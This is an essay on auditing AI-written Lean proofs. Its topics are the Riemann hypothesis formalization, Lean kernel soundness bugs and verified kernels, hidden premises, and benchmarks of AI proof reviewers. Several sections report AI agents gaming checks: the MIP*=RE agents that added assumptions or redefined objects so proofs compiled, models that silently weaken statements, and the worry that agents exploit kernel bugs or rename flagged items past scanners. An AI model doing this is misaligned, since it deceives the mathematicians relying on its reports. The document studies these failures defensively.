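The statement is Mathlib's and takes two lines of code: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the conditions by removing them one at a time. Without the clause about even numbers, the statement is false, because zeta is zero at −2. The clause about 1 is unnecessary, because the value Mathlib assigns to zeta there, about −0.977, isn't zero. Alpöge also proved four related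 theorems, and all five statements, with the definitions written for them and the list of axioms, come to about twenty lines.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. He also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build with the official ones and found them identical byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definition of the zeta function. Community members wrote a separate file with just the statement, importing only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

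These checks rule out a hidden premise even though nobody has read the whole proof. Apart from an error in the kernel, a premise can enter a Lean theorem only as a hypothesis in its statement, as an axiom, or through a definition that the statement uses. This statement has no hypotheses beyond the conditions on s, and the proof uses only the three standard axioms. The definitions are all in Mathlib, where experts had examined them years before.

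The 17 million lines may well include a lemma equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. That would be harmless, because the kernel has accepted a proof of the lemma from the same three axioms, and that proof can't use the final theorem, which comes later. The two-page argument, by contrast, rests on a bound for the Mertens function "by standard estimates". Formalizing that argument in Lean before November would have required proving the bound, adding it to the theorem's statement as a hypothesis, declaring it as an axiom or writing `sorry`. A reviewer could spot any of the last three in a minute.

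For the same reason, odd definitions inside the proof don't matter. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares Anthropic's earlier proof with the papers it follows. Some of the proof's intermediate results covered only special cases, and others used different definitions, but the final theorem was still Fermat's Last Theorem as Mathlib states it.

A proof assistant's check does not cover any prose version of the proof. For example, a reader who has followed only Rubinstein's unfinished guide to Alpöge's proof has seen a conditional result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change an argument while translating it, so that Lean accepts a different proof from the one on paper.

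On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues released a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran comparator on it for five hours, and all six kernels accepted it. The shorter version uses a different release of Mathlib from the longer one. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland pointed out that some lower-level definitions differ between the two releases and that nobody had formally checked that the statements are equivalent. It would be surprising if they weren't.

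### Bugs in the kernel

The argument so far depends on the kernel working correctly. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that during Lean 3's entire release history, nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel, meaning one that would allow a false theorem. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added features to make it faster, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in the Lean 4 kernel.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean accepted it because the kernel had skipped a check on certain complicated type definitions, which made it possible to prove anything (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report. Comparator could not protect against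 the bug because it relied on the same kernel (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

A week-old copy of nanoda, the best-known independent kernel, also accepted the disproof, although an independent kernel should have caught it. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in another programming language, Rust. It made the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but that copy still had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had just fixed. Kumar's file exploited the bugs in both kernels.

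Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the episode to criticise the whole approach in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a kernel had let through, and he compared using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down.

Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI system specialised for security, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection. Independent checkers can catch bad proofs that the kernel accepts, but these proofs were deliberate attacks, and nobody had believed them. The Collatz file suggests that a reviewer should use more than one checker and keep them up to date.

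Some people feared that an AI agent would look for a kernel bug when it couldn't find a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an agent try this without being told to. He thought the real remedy was a checker with a mathematical proof of its own correctness, and he supervised Claude in writing one, called con-leche.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes what the proof about con-leche establishes. If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is a model in set theory in which they all hold. Con-leche therefore can't accept a contradiction, as long as that set theory is consistent. The proof has to assume something of this kind, since Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent system this strong from proving its own consistency.

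People use con-leche to settle doubts about the official Lean kernel, but that same kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This apparent circularity could let a false theorem through only if the official kernel had accepted a faulty proof about con-leche, that proof concealed a bug in con-leche, and the false theorem triggered the bug.

A more realistic worry is a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

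Sutherland reports that con-leche checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in Alpöge's proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean 4.36.0 stopped without a verdict because it did not support one type in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version. A reviewer should not count such a stop as an acceptance or a rejection.

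Even a perfect kernel would be useless if the logic it implements were inconsistent. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 work, which translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's and back. Translating the type theory into set theory requires *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory can't prove they exist.

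Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that Lean's logic proves a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals proves it. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as such a statement, for example using Lagarias's inequality. A mathematician who distrusts type theory but accepts those cardinals could therefore conclude from a Lean proof of the hypothesis that set theory with them also proves it.

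## Finding assumptions hidden in formal statements and definitions

When a Lean proof uses only the three standard axioms, any other assumption must be in the theorem's hypotheses or in the definitions its statement uses. Most papers need definitions that Mathlib lacks, and the AI agent that writes the proof usually writes those too.

Premises often enter a proof through *statement drift*, a change to a formal statement or definition that leaves the intended claim unproved. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when an agent can't prove a step, adds the missing fact as a hypothesis, and moves on because the file compiles.

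### Common hiding places

The simplest case is an extra hypothesis. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, use the inequality √(xy) ≤ (x + y)/2, which holds for all non-negative numbers. An agent could weaken it by stating it only for numbers from 1 upwards:

```
theorem mean_weak (x y : ℝ) (hx : 1 ≤ x) (hy : 1 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2
```

A theorem's hypothesis can also be stated far from the theorem itself. Let `Robin` again stand for Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

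```
variable [Fact Robin]

theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := rh_of_robin Fact.out
```

Lean adds the assumption on the first line to the theorem on the last line, even if hundreds of lines separate them, so the last line only looks like an unconditional proof. The command `#check @main` prints the full statement, including the assumption.

A *structure* in Lean bundles several pieces of data together, and some of the pieces can be proofs.

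```
structure PrimePairs where
  p : ℕ → ℕ
  q : ℕ → ℕ
  ok : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 ≤ n →
    (p n).Prime ∧ (q n).Prime ∧ p n + q n = 2 * n

theorem goldbach (S : PrimePairs) (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n :=
  ⟨S.p n, S.q n, S.ok n hn⟩
```

The hypothesis `S : PrimePairs` assumes Goldbach's conjecture, although it reads like "let S be a table of pairs of primes". The condition `ok` requires the table to contain, for every even number from 4 upwards, a pair of primes that sums to it, so constructing such a table would prove the conjecture. A prose proof that says "let p(n) be the smallest suitable prime" has the same fault, but the fault is harder to see in the formal version because the condition may be in another file.

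A definition can make a theorem true automatically. Suppose a paper proves that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, and an agent translates it like this:

```
def triangle (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n * (n + 1) / 2

theorem sum_formula (n : ℕ) : triangle n = n * (n + 1) / 2 := rfl
```

The agent has defined `triangle n` as the formula instead of the sum, so the theorem only states that the formula equals itself.

If nothing can satisfy a theorem's hypotheses, the theorem is true but useless, and a small slip is enough to cause this. In his post for the Xena Project, Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This statement would be harmless as the goal of a proof, since nobody could prove it, but anyone who assumed it as a hypothesis could prove anything.

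```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n

theorem oops (h : Fermat) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  False.elim (h 3 0 0 0 le_rfl (by norm_num))
```

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters too. Here are two versions of the bound on the Mertens function M(x):

```
∀ ε > (0:ℝ), ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ x ≥ (1:ℝ), |M x| ≤ C * x ^ (1/2 + ε)

∀ ε > (0:ℝ), ∀ x ≥ (1:ℝ), ∃ C : ℝ, |M x| ≤ C * x ^ (1/2 + ε)
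```

The first is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, but the second is trivial because C can depend on x, so C = |M(x)| always works. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* reports a case of this in a project on sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers. The paper's theorem needs one constant for all cases, but the Lean version allowed a different constant for each case.

Assumptions can also be hidden in default values. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined.

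```
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num

example : √(-4 : ℝ) = 0 := Real.sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos (by norm_num)

example : (12 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 7) = 1 := by norm_num
```

The third line differs slightly because Lean treats `1 / 7` as whole-number division, which rounds down to 0, and 12⁰ is 1. Mickus and Petkevičius found this expression in the work of an AI agent. Defaults are convenient and do no harm when a theorem excludes the undefined cases. But Lean defines the sum of a divergent series as 0, so a theorem that some infinite sum is at most 1 may be true only because the sum doesn't exist. A reviewer should look for a separate proof that the series converges.

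### One `sorry` and 114 unfinished claims

The best record of statement drift comes from a successful project. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a proof of about a hundred pages into Lean, and published the history of what went wrong.

The theorem MIP\* = RE concerns a referee who questions two provers, who share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. With their help, the referee can verify the answer to any problem for which a computer program would eventually confirm every "yes", including whether a given program ever stops. The agents worked on one important step, a test in which the referee checks whether both provers are answering from the same low-degree polynomial. This step was a good choice because the analysis of an earlier version of the test had a gap, which affected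 several results that relied on it, including the original proof of MIP\* = RE.

The FormalFlow system uses a plan, called a *blueprint*, that links each claim in the paper to its *declaration* in Lean (a named definition or theorem) and records what the claim depends on. At first the team counted a task as finished when its theorem compiled. Agents could meet that standard by assuming that an object exists instead of constructing it. The resulting theorem is conditional, and anyone who uses it later has to supply the object.

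On 29 April, 114 of the 283 declarations in the project's blueprint were not fully formalised. The team had marked 74 of these "not ready" and 40 only "stated". The work nevertheless looked nearly complete, because the project's only `sorry` was in the main theorem. The `sorry` count stayed at one for 335 commits, until 8 May.

Three of the faults that Lu and colleagues describe match hiding places above.

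- One lemma was supposed to construct a quantum measurement by solving an optimisation problem. An early Lean version took it as a hypothesis that the measurement existed and had some of the required properties.
- The paper proves that an operator, defined as a sum over the edges of a network, equals a certain matrix expression. An early draft defined the operator as the matrix expression, so there was nothing left to prove.
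- Another lemma needed projections close to a given measurement, acting on the same space. The Lean statement didn't require the same space, and an agent satisfied it with a trivial projection on an unrelated one-dimensional space. The proof compiled but was no use to the next step.

In May the agents restored the intended statements, and the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten. Each new `sorry` marked a proof that had already been missing, so the project was no further from completion than before. Agents filled in the last missing proof on 23 May.

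Some changes to a statement are legitimate, because the paper itself can be wrong. When the paper and the Lean code disagreed, an agent wrote a note, and a person decided which to correct. The 25 notes led to two corrected conditions in the published theorem and several corrected error bounds. Such a record lets a reviewer distinguish a correction that a person approved from an assumption that an agent added to get past a difficulty.

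Lu and colleagues also wrote two automatic scanners. One flags a hypothesis that repeats the theorem's conclusion. The other, the "proof-debt" scanner, examines declarations linked to the paper's results and flags names associated with unproved intermediate assumptions. Both scanners at first only reported findings, but later they could block code changes. When the team ran the final proof-debt scanner on old versions of the code, it flagged 63 declarations on 6 May and none from 11 May, when the team added the scanner to the automatic checks, to 5 June.

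The proof was still incomplete when the count reached zero, and the last `sorry` remained for another twelve days. A scanner that relies on names will also miss an assumption with a harmless-sounding name, and an agent could clear a flag by renaming the flagged item. The scanner for repeated conclusions would catch "A, therefore A", but it would probably miss Robin's inequality used as a hypothesis for the Riemann hypothesis, because proving the two equivalent requires a substantial argument. Neither scanner is designed to catch the redefined operator, which involves no suspicious hypothesis. The team therefore kept reviewing definitions and constructions separately. More than half of the project's 21,651 review comments and reports concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper.

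The finished library has 126,367 lines, no `sorry` and only the standard axioms. Someone who co-wrote the original paper on the test audited the main statement, then worked with the team to check the definitions it relies on. Thomas Vidick has since used the library to complete a Lean proof of MIP\* = RE.

### Checked theorems that miss the target

Sometimes a Lean proof is correct but proves a different theorem from the one the paper claims. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. OpenAI released the code alongside the papers and had not claimed that the theorems matched. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but it does not prove the conjecture.

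Mickus and Petkevičius try to expose this kind of mismatch by giving each claim two scores from 0 to 4. The technical score measures how completely Lean has checked the proof and everything it depends on. The credited score measures how much of the source's claim the proof has established, and it can't be higher than the technical score. A complete proof of a weakened statement might get a technical score of 3 and a credited score of 0.

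They applied the scores to a campaign on the platform Prove2Me, where people and AI agents are formalising ways to multiply n-bit numbers in fewer than roughly n log n steps. On 15 November 2026, the platform listed 254 of the campaign's 289 entries (88%) as proved. The campaign's ten main goals, called missions, were less advanced.

| Missions | State on the platform | What the audit found |
|---:|---|---|
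| 3 | Proved | The full claim |
| 2 | Proved | The claim for particular fixed numbers only |
| 2 | Open | A faithful plan with one step missing |
| 3 | Open | A target with no conditions, based on a proposal that had five |

The targets in the last three missions omitted hypotheses instead of adding them. The original proposals were conditional results that relied on five unproved assumptions, but the platform listed their conclusions as targets without those assumptions. Mickus and Petkevičius give these missions a credited score of 0. That seems harsh for targets that nobody claims to have proved, but readers can take it as a warning not to treat the original proposals as support for them.

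The AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also worked on one of these three targets in a two-day session. It produced 21 theorems, and Lean accepted them all with only the standard axioms. They included numerical bounds, rules for running a program and facts about polynomials, but none helped close any open step on which the target depended. The model also spent several turns on lemmas that treated 1,152 as the number of input vectors, before it checked the project's data file and found that 1,152 was the number of coefficients in a polynomial.

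The audit covered one campaign and one session with an agent, and one person judged whether the statements were faithful. It relied on the platform's own record that Lean had accepted the proofs. Even so, it shows why a list of checked theorems is weak evidence of progress. A reviewer should start from the open steps and check which theorems those steps would use.

A nearly complete formalisation can still contain an unproved premise. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories*, Enomoto (2026) proves several cases of a conjecture that there are equally many of two kinds of algebraic collection at every size. Enomoto worked on the paper with several AI models and asked one of them, GPT-5.6-Sol, to formalise it. The model worked continuously for eight days. On the second day it found gaps in two of the proofs, which several AI reviews had missed,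 and it later repaired them.

When Enomoto's project compared its Lean code with the manuscript on 9 August, two branches of the main theorem still depended on hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Further work removed these hypotheses by the next day. Translating the proofs into Lean had exposed gaps in them, but only the comparison with the paper revealed the extra hypotheses.

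### Testing whether a statement matches the paper

Making that comparison by hand is slow for a large project, so several groups have automated part of it. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* presents LeanTrail, which starts from the definitions, lemmas and theorems in a paper. For each one, a text search selects 20 candidates from the Lean code, and a language model judges whether any of them means the same thing. An ordinary program separately checks whether the proof depends on `sorry`. The model isn't given the result of this check and can't overrule it, so it may misjudge what a statement means but can't cause an unfinished proof to be reported as finished.

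In LeanTrail's evaluation on 98 items from three projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 91.8% of the items correctly and GPT-6 Sol 92.5%. Both models almost always recognised the 50 items that had no counterpart in the Lean code or its blueprint, which raised their overall accuracy. They misclassified roughly one in six or seven of the other 48.

When Gemini labelled an item fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it identified only 52.4% of the fully formalised items, because it flagged harmless differences such as a rounded threshold. Only seven items were fully formalised, so these percentages are rough. For an audit, GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are less harmful, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never recheck a statement that a model has passed. Running the same model twice doesn't help much, because repeated runs agreed on at least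 96 of the 98 items, including most of the ones they got wrong.

Lean can supply evidence about a statement, such as a proof that the statement is false or that its hypotheses contradict each other. *ProofPatch* (2026) compares this kind of evidence with an AI judge. On 143 graduate-level statements, the judge flagged 78 as unfaithful, only 40 of them correctly. Lean's evidence flagged eight, seven of them correctly. It also exposed two versions of a number theory exercise that were labeled faithful in the test but are false at n = 0. But Lean's evidence misses most unfaithful statements, because a weakened theorem is usually still true and Lean can't refute it. Over the whole test of about 1,500 statements, the judge flagged 906, while the strictest form of Lean's evidence flagged 47.

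A finished proof is also some evidence that its definitions are right. Buzzard considers the proof in Axiom's code by far the strongest evidence that the company stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly. An error in one of the many definitions could easily have made the statement false, and then no proof would exist. This reasoning does not rule out an error that weakens the statement, because a weaker statement is easier to prove.

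Another tool, Lean Atlas by Banri Yanahama and Akiyoshi Sannai, leaves the judgement to people and uses Lean's dependency graph to narrow down what they have to read.

### The Connes rigidity conjecture

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 included a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups with two technical properties, called ICC and property (T). Each group can be used to build an algebra of operators, its *group von Neumann algebra*, and Connes conjectured that this algebra determines the group. OpenAI's construction gives infinitely many different groups of this kind that all have the same algebra.

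In September, theHigherGeometer shared the abstract of a paper in which Nielsen says the disproof is invalid and the conjecture remains open. Nielsen reports tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, finding two independent reasons why it fails, and proving both in Lean without `sorry`.

Two sound Lean proofs can't contradict each other. If Nielsen and OpenAI had proved contradictory theorems about the same definitions, anyone could combine their files into a proof that 0 = 1, which would mean that Lean's kernel had a bug. Without such a bug, either their definitions differ or their theorems are compatible. So a Lean proof that something fails is not enough to refute OpenAI's claim. Nielsen also has to identify a definition or hypothesis in OpenAI's code that departs from Connes's conjecture.

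Other sources support the disproof. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026), a mathematics paper from August, describes OpenAI's groups as having both required properties and also presents a pair of groups as a counterexample. If that pair works, the conjecture is false regardless of any errors in OpenAI's code. The online encyclopedia MathWorld credits OpenAI with the counterexample. The human audit of the ten results found no confirmed error in this one, though it had only one report on it. None of these sources answers Nielsen point by point, but the disproof stands on present evidence.

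### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean, which "all but guarantees its correctness". According to the description of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, the main theorem is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time.

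Bastounis and colleagues objected that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one, and gave two examples. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper bounds the derivatives of one function, up to order m, by the derivatives of another up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, because its proof uses a different infinite series. The Lean bound is weaker, so it doesn't confirm the one in the paper. The second example is an estimate involving the pressure, where the Lean version has an extra term that depends on how steeply the difference between two solutions varies in space. Its proof also takes a different route.

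They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim the written proof is wrong. So nobody in this dispute denies that the equations can break down.

OpenAI has a partial defence. In its repository, it promises Lean versions of the paper's "results", and a Lean proof can reach the same result by another route. Mickus and Petkevičius cite the case as an example of drifting hypotheses, but under their own rules a fully checked helper lemma needs no comparison with the paper, because it can't make a faithful main theorem false. However, the estimates in the lemmas are also results in the paper, and a reader might reasonably assume that Lean has checked them. Bastounis and colleagues are right that the written proof still needs ordinary refereeing.

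They also argue that removing every ambiguity from mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will stop. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out comparing one lemma with its translation.

One of their smaller experiments is more relevant to circular arguments. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but ChatGPT produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². When formalizing a paper's argument, an agent could likewise replace a circular step with a valid one. The Lean proof would then be sound, but the paper's argument would still be circular.

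### An audit checklist

This checklist is for a paper that comes with Lean code. If the main statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, the first three checks may be enough to rule out a hidden premise.

1. Write down the paper's main theorem before opening the Lean code, then find the declaration that is supposed to state it. If there isn't one, Lean has not checked the paper's claim.
2. Print the full statement with `#check @name` and copy out every hypothesis, including any in square brackets.
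3. Put the intended statement in a challenge file and run comparator. Rute recommends challenge files that import nothing beyond Mathlib, because they give the proof a clear target.
4. Open every structure that the statement uses and list the fields that are claims and not just data. For each claim, find the place where the code constructs an object that satisfies it.
5. Compare each new definition with the one in the paper. If `rfl` proves something that the paper needs an argument for, the definition may already contain the theorem.
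6. Find one concrete example that satisfies all the hypotheses at once. If that proves difficult, try to derive a contradiction from them.
7. Try 0, negative numbers, the empty set and a divergent series wherever the statement allows them. Check every division, root and logarithm, and check that Lean reads each fraction as a fraction.
8. For each constant, write down what it may depend on in the paper and what it may depend on in Lean.
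9. Add any hypothesis that the paper's theorem doesn't have to the premise record, and try to derive it from the conclusion. If the derivation works, the Lean proof may be an equivalent-strength reduction.
10. Ask someone who did not write the code to confirm the match, and record the version they read. They need to look again after any change to the statement or to a definition beneath it.

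## How well AI models detect circular proofs

Lean can check a proof only after someone has translated it into code, so people and other AI models have to review the rest. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show how often AI reviewers accept bad proofs, but they provide less evidence about circular proofs, which make up only a few percent of the failures that researchers have classified.

### How often AI-written proofs are circular

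Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, gave 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level, to ten models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the proofs and marked each one for ten kinds of error. Two of these are relevant here:

- *Circular reasoning* is using the desired conclusion, or an equivalent reformulation of it, as an explicit or hidden premise.
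- A *hidden assumption* is applying a theorem or operation without establishing its conditions, for example swapping a limit and an infinite sum.

The first definition covers equivalent-strength reductions as well as circular arguments. The second mostly covers ordinary gaps, since the missing condition is often routine to check. Hidden assumptions, logical violations, vague arguments and incomplete proofs were the dominant errors in every model, and circular reasoning was much less common.

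These labels are rough. People checked 240 of the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed, but they marked each proof only as pass or fail, so they did not test the labels. Two of the proofs the judge called circular show how much the label depends on what the reader takes as known.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third by saying that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. The proof is circular if the shortest-path fact is itself derived from the inequality, as it is in most axiom systems. A reader whose starting assumptions include that fact would accept the proof.

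The other proof concerns the sequence 1, 1 + d, 1 + 2d and so on, and has to show that it contains an infinite geometric sequence exactly when d is rational. Gemini first assumed that the geometric sequence exists and deduced that d is positive. It then reused that conclusion in the converse direction, where it had to prove that the geometric sequence exists. That is circular, but one sentence would repair the proof, because the problem says that no term is less than 1, which already rules out a negative d.

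For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026 on 245 harder problems from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams and a student contest. They too count a proof as circular if it uses "an equivalent proposition" as a premise. They classified the failed proofs of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting (GPT-5.5-xhigh) and the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

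| Main fault in the failed proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Circular reasoning | 4 (4.3%) | 11 (6.2%) |
| A condition that the problem does not give | 10 (10.6%) | 16 (9.0%) |
| Unjustified logical leap | 13 (13.8%) | 41 (23.2%) |
| Trying to prove the wrong thing | 27 (28.7%) | 36 (20.3%) |
| Everything else | 40 (42.6%) | 73 (41.2%) |
| All failures | 94 | 177 |

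About one failure in twenty was therefore circular. The true share may be higher, because some of the logical leaps may hide circular reasoning. An automatic verifier decided which proofs had failed, so the table also leaves out any circular proof it accepted. These are exam and textbook problems, which have proofs of reasonable length. On an open problem, a model that can't find a proof may be more likely to assume what it needs.

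In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts grade 5,062 proofs that o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models wrote for competition problems. The experts labelled each proof only as correct or incorrect, so the totals don't show how many were circular.

### Attempts to prove false statements

All of these models now have stronger successors. For some of those, there is a test of a related habit, which is claiming a proof where none can exist. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe the evaluation platform MathArena, which includes a test called BrokenArXiv. It asks a model to try to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted, and another model scores the response:

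- 0 points for claiming to have proved the statement
- 1 point for silently proving a different statement, for example by adding an assumption and calling it "standard"
- 2 points for admitting to a changed statement, an incomplete proof or an inability to prove the claim
- 3 points for pointing out that the claim is false

A model that always gave up would score 66.7%. On the October 2026 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 39.8%. A score that low means Gemini often claimed a proof or silently changed the statement. GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses to the August questions. It called the statement false in 77 of them and said in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. A year earlier, the models in the Open Proof Corpus had admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions,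 and all but five of those admissions came from o3.

This is a large improvement in honesty, but it may not carry over to circular proofs of true statements. A model working on a false claim may find a counterexample or a contradiction. A circular proof of a true claim can consist entirely of true sentences, so the model has no such clue that the proof is flawed.

### AI models as reviewers

To test models as reviewers, Kong and colleagues collected 888 AI-written proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training had labelled each proof as valid or invalid and marked its first fatal error and any smaller ones before it. Each AI reviewer had to give a verdict and explain it. A reviewer's *true negative rate* is the share of invalid proofs it rejects.

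| Reviewer | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejection score when reasons count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |

For the last column, another model compared the reviewer's reasons with the experts' notes. A rejection earned full credit if it identified every relevant error, three quarters if it found the fatal error but missed some smaller ones, and half if it missed the fatal error. These scores are generous, because a reviewer that rejected every invalid proof for the wrong reason would get 50. Across the eleven models tested, the average fell by 12.3 points when reasons were counted.

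The test is also harsher than everyday reviewing, because a proof counted as invalid even if its only fault was a small slip that the author could easily fix, and because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an AI verifier had given conflicting verdicts. On the easier competition proofs of the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement rate between two human judges.

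GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 invalid proofs. The faults it missed included 51 logical leaps, 15 miscalculations, 14 incomplete arguments and 3 circular arguments. Intern-S2 accepted 251 invalid proofs, including 6 circular ones. Kong and colleagues conclude that reviewers struggle most with faults that can be detected only by considering the whole argument.

There is good reason to expect this. A reviewer can find a miscalculation by looking at one line, but has to compare a premise with the theorem to spot a circular argument, and has to notice something absent to spot a missing case. One of the 888 proofs is meant to show that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It argues, with only a minor slip, that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and so must be a circle, but it never proves that a shortest curve exists. An old joke by the mathematician Oskar Perron shows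 why this matters. Let N be the largest whole number. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be larger still, which is impossible, so N must be 1. Each step follows from the assumption that a largest whole number exists, which is false.

The counts are weaker evidence because Kong and colleagues don't say how many of the 888 proofs have each fault. Logical leaps may be the most often missed fault only because they were common. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a detection rate for circular proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh may have caught most of them, or the set may have contained only three circular proofs.

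### Skill in proving and skill in rejecting

Kong and colleagues found that models that were better at proving also tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs. They tested both skills on 31 exam problems and 91 proofs of them. The rank correlation between the two skills was 0.78, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. One exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which ranked third of eleven at proving and seventh at rejecting invalid proofs.

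Knowing how to prove a theorem helps a reviewer see what a complete proof must contain. But the verdict also depends on how much detail the reviewer demands, and models that were better at proving theorems tended to demand too much. The rank correlation between a model's proving ability and its rate of accepting valid proofs was −0.49. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs in the full test, 94 of them for being too brief or for harmless differences in convention.

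Strictness doesn't explain everything. Only 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failures were incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps, yet it let 25 such faults through in other proofs. Perhaps a model that can easily fill a gap in a proof fails to detect it.

Models are also poor judges of their own work. Of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested in the Open Proof Corpus, three were less accurate at judging their own proofs than at judging other models' proofs. An AI research agent's approval of its own paper should therefore be treated as weak evidence that the paper is correct.

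### How often an acceptance is right

A reviewer's rates don't directly tell an editor how far to trust an acceptance, because that also depends on how many of the submissions are valid. Suppose 1,000 proofs arrive and 10% of them are valid. Using GPT-5.5-xhigh's rates:

| | Submitted | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid proofs | 100 | 79 | 21 |
| Invalid proofs | 900 | 240 | 660 |
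| Total | 1,000 | 319 | 681 |

Only 79 of the 319 accepted proofs, about a quarter, are valid. The reviewer makes mistakes on a similar share of valid and invalid proofs, but most acceptances are wrong because there are nine times as many invalid proofs. If half the submissions were valid, three quarters of the acceptances would be right. With Claude Opus 4.8's more lenient rates and 10% valid submissions, about 15% would be right.

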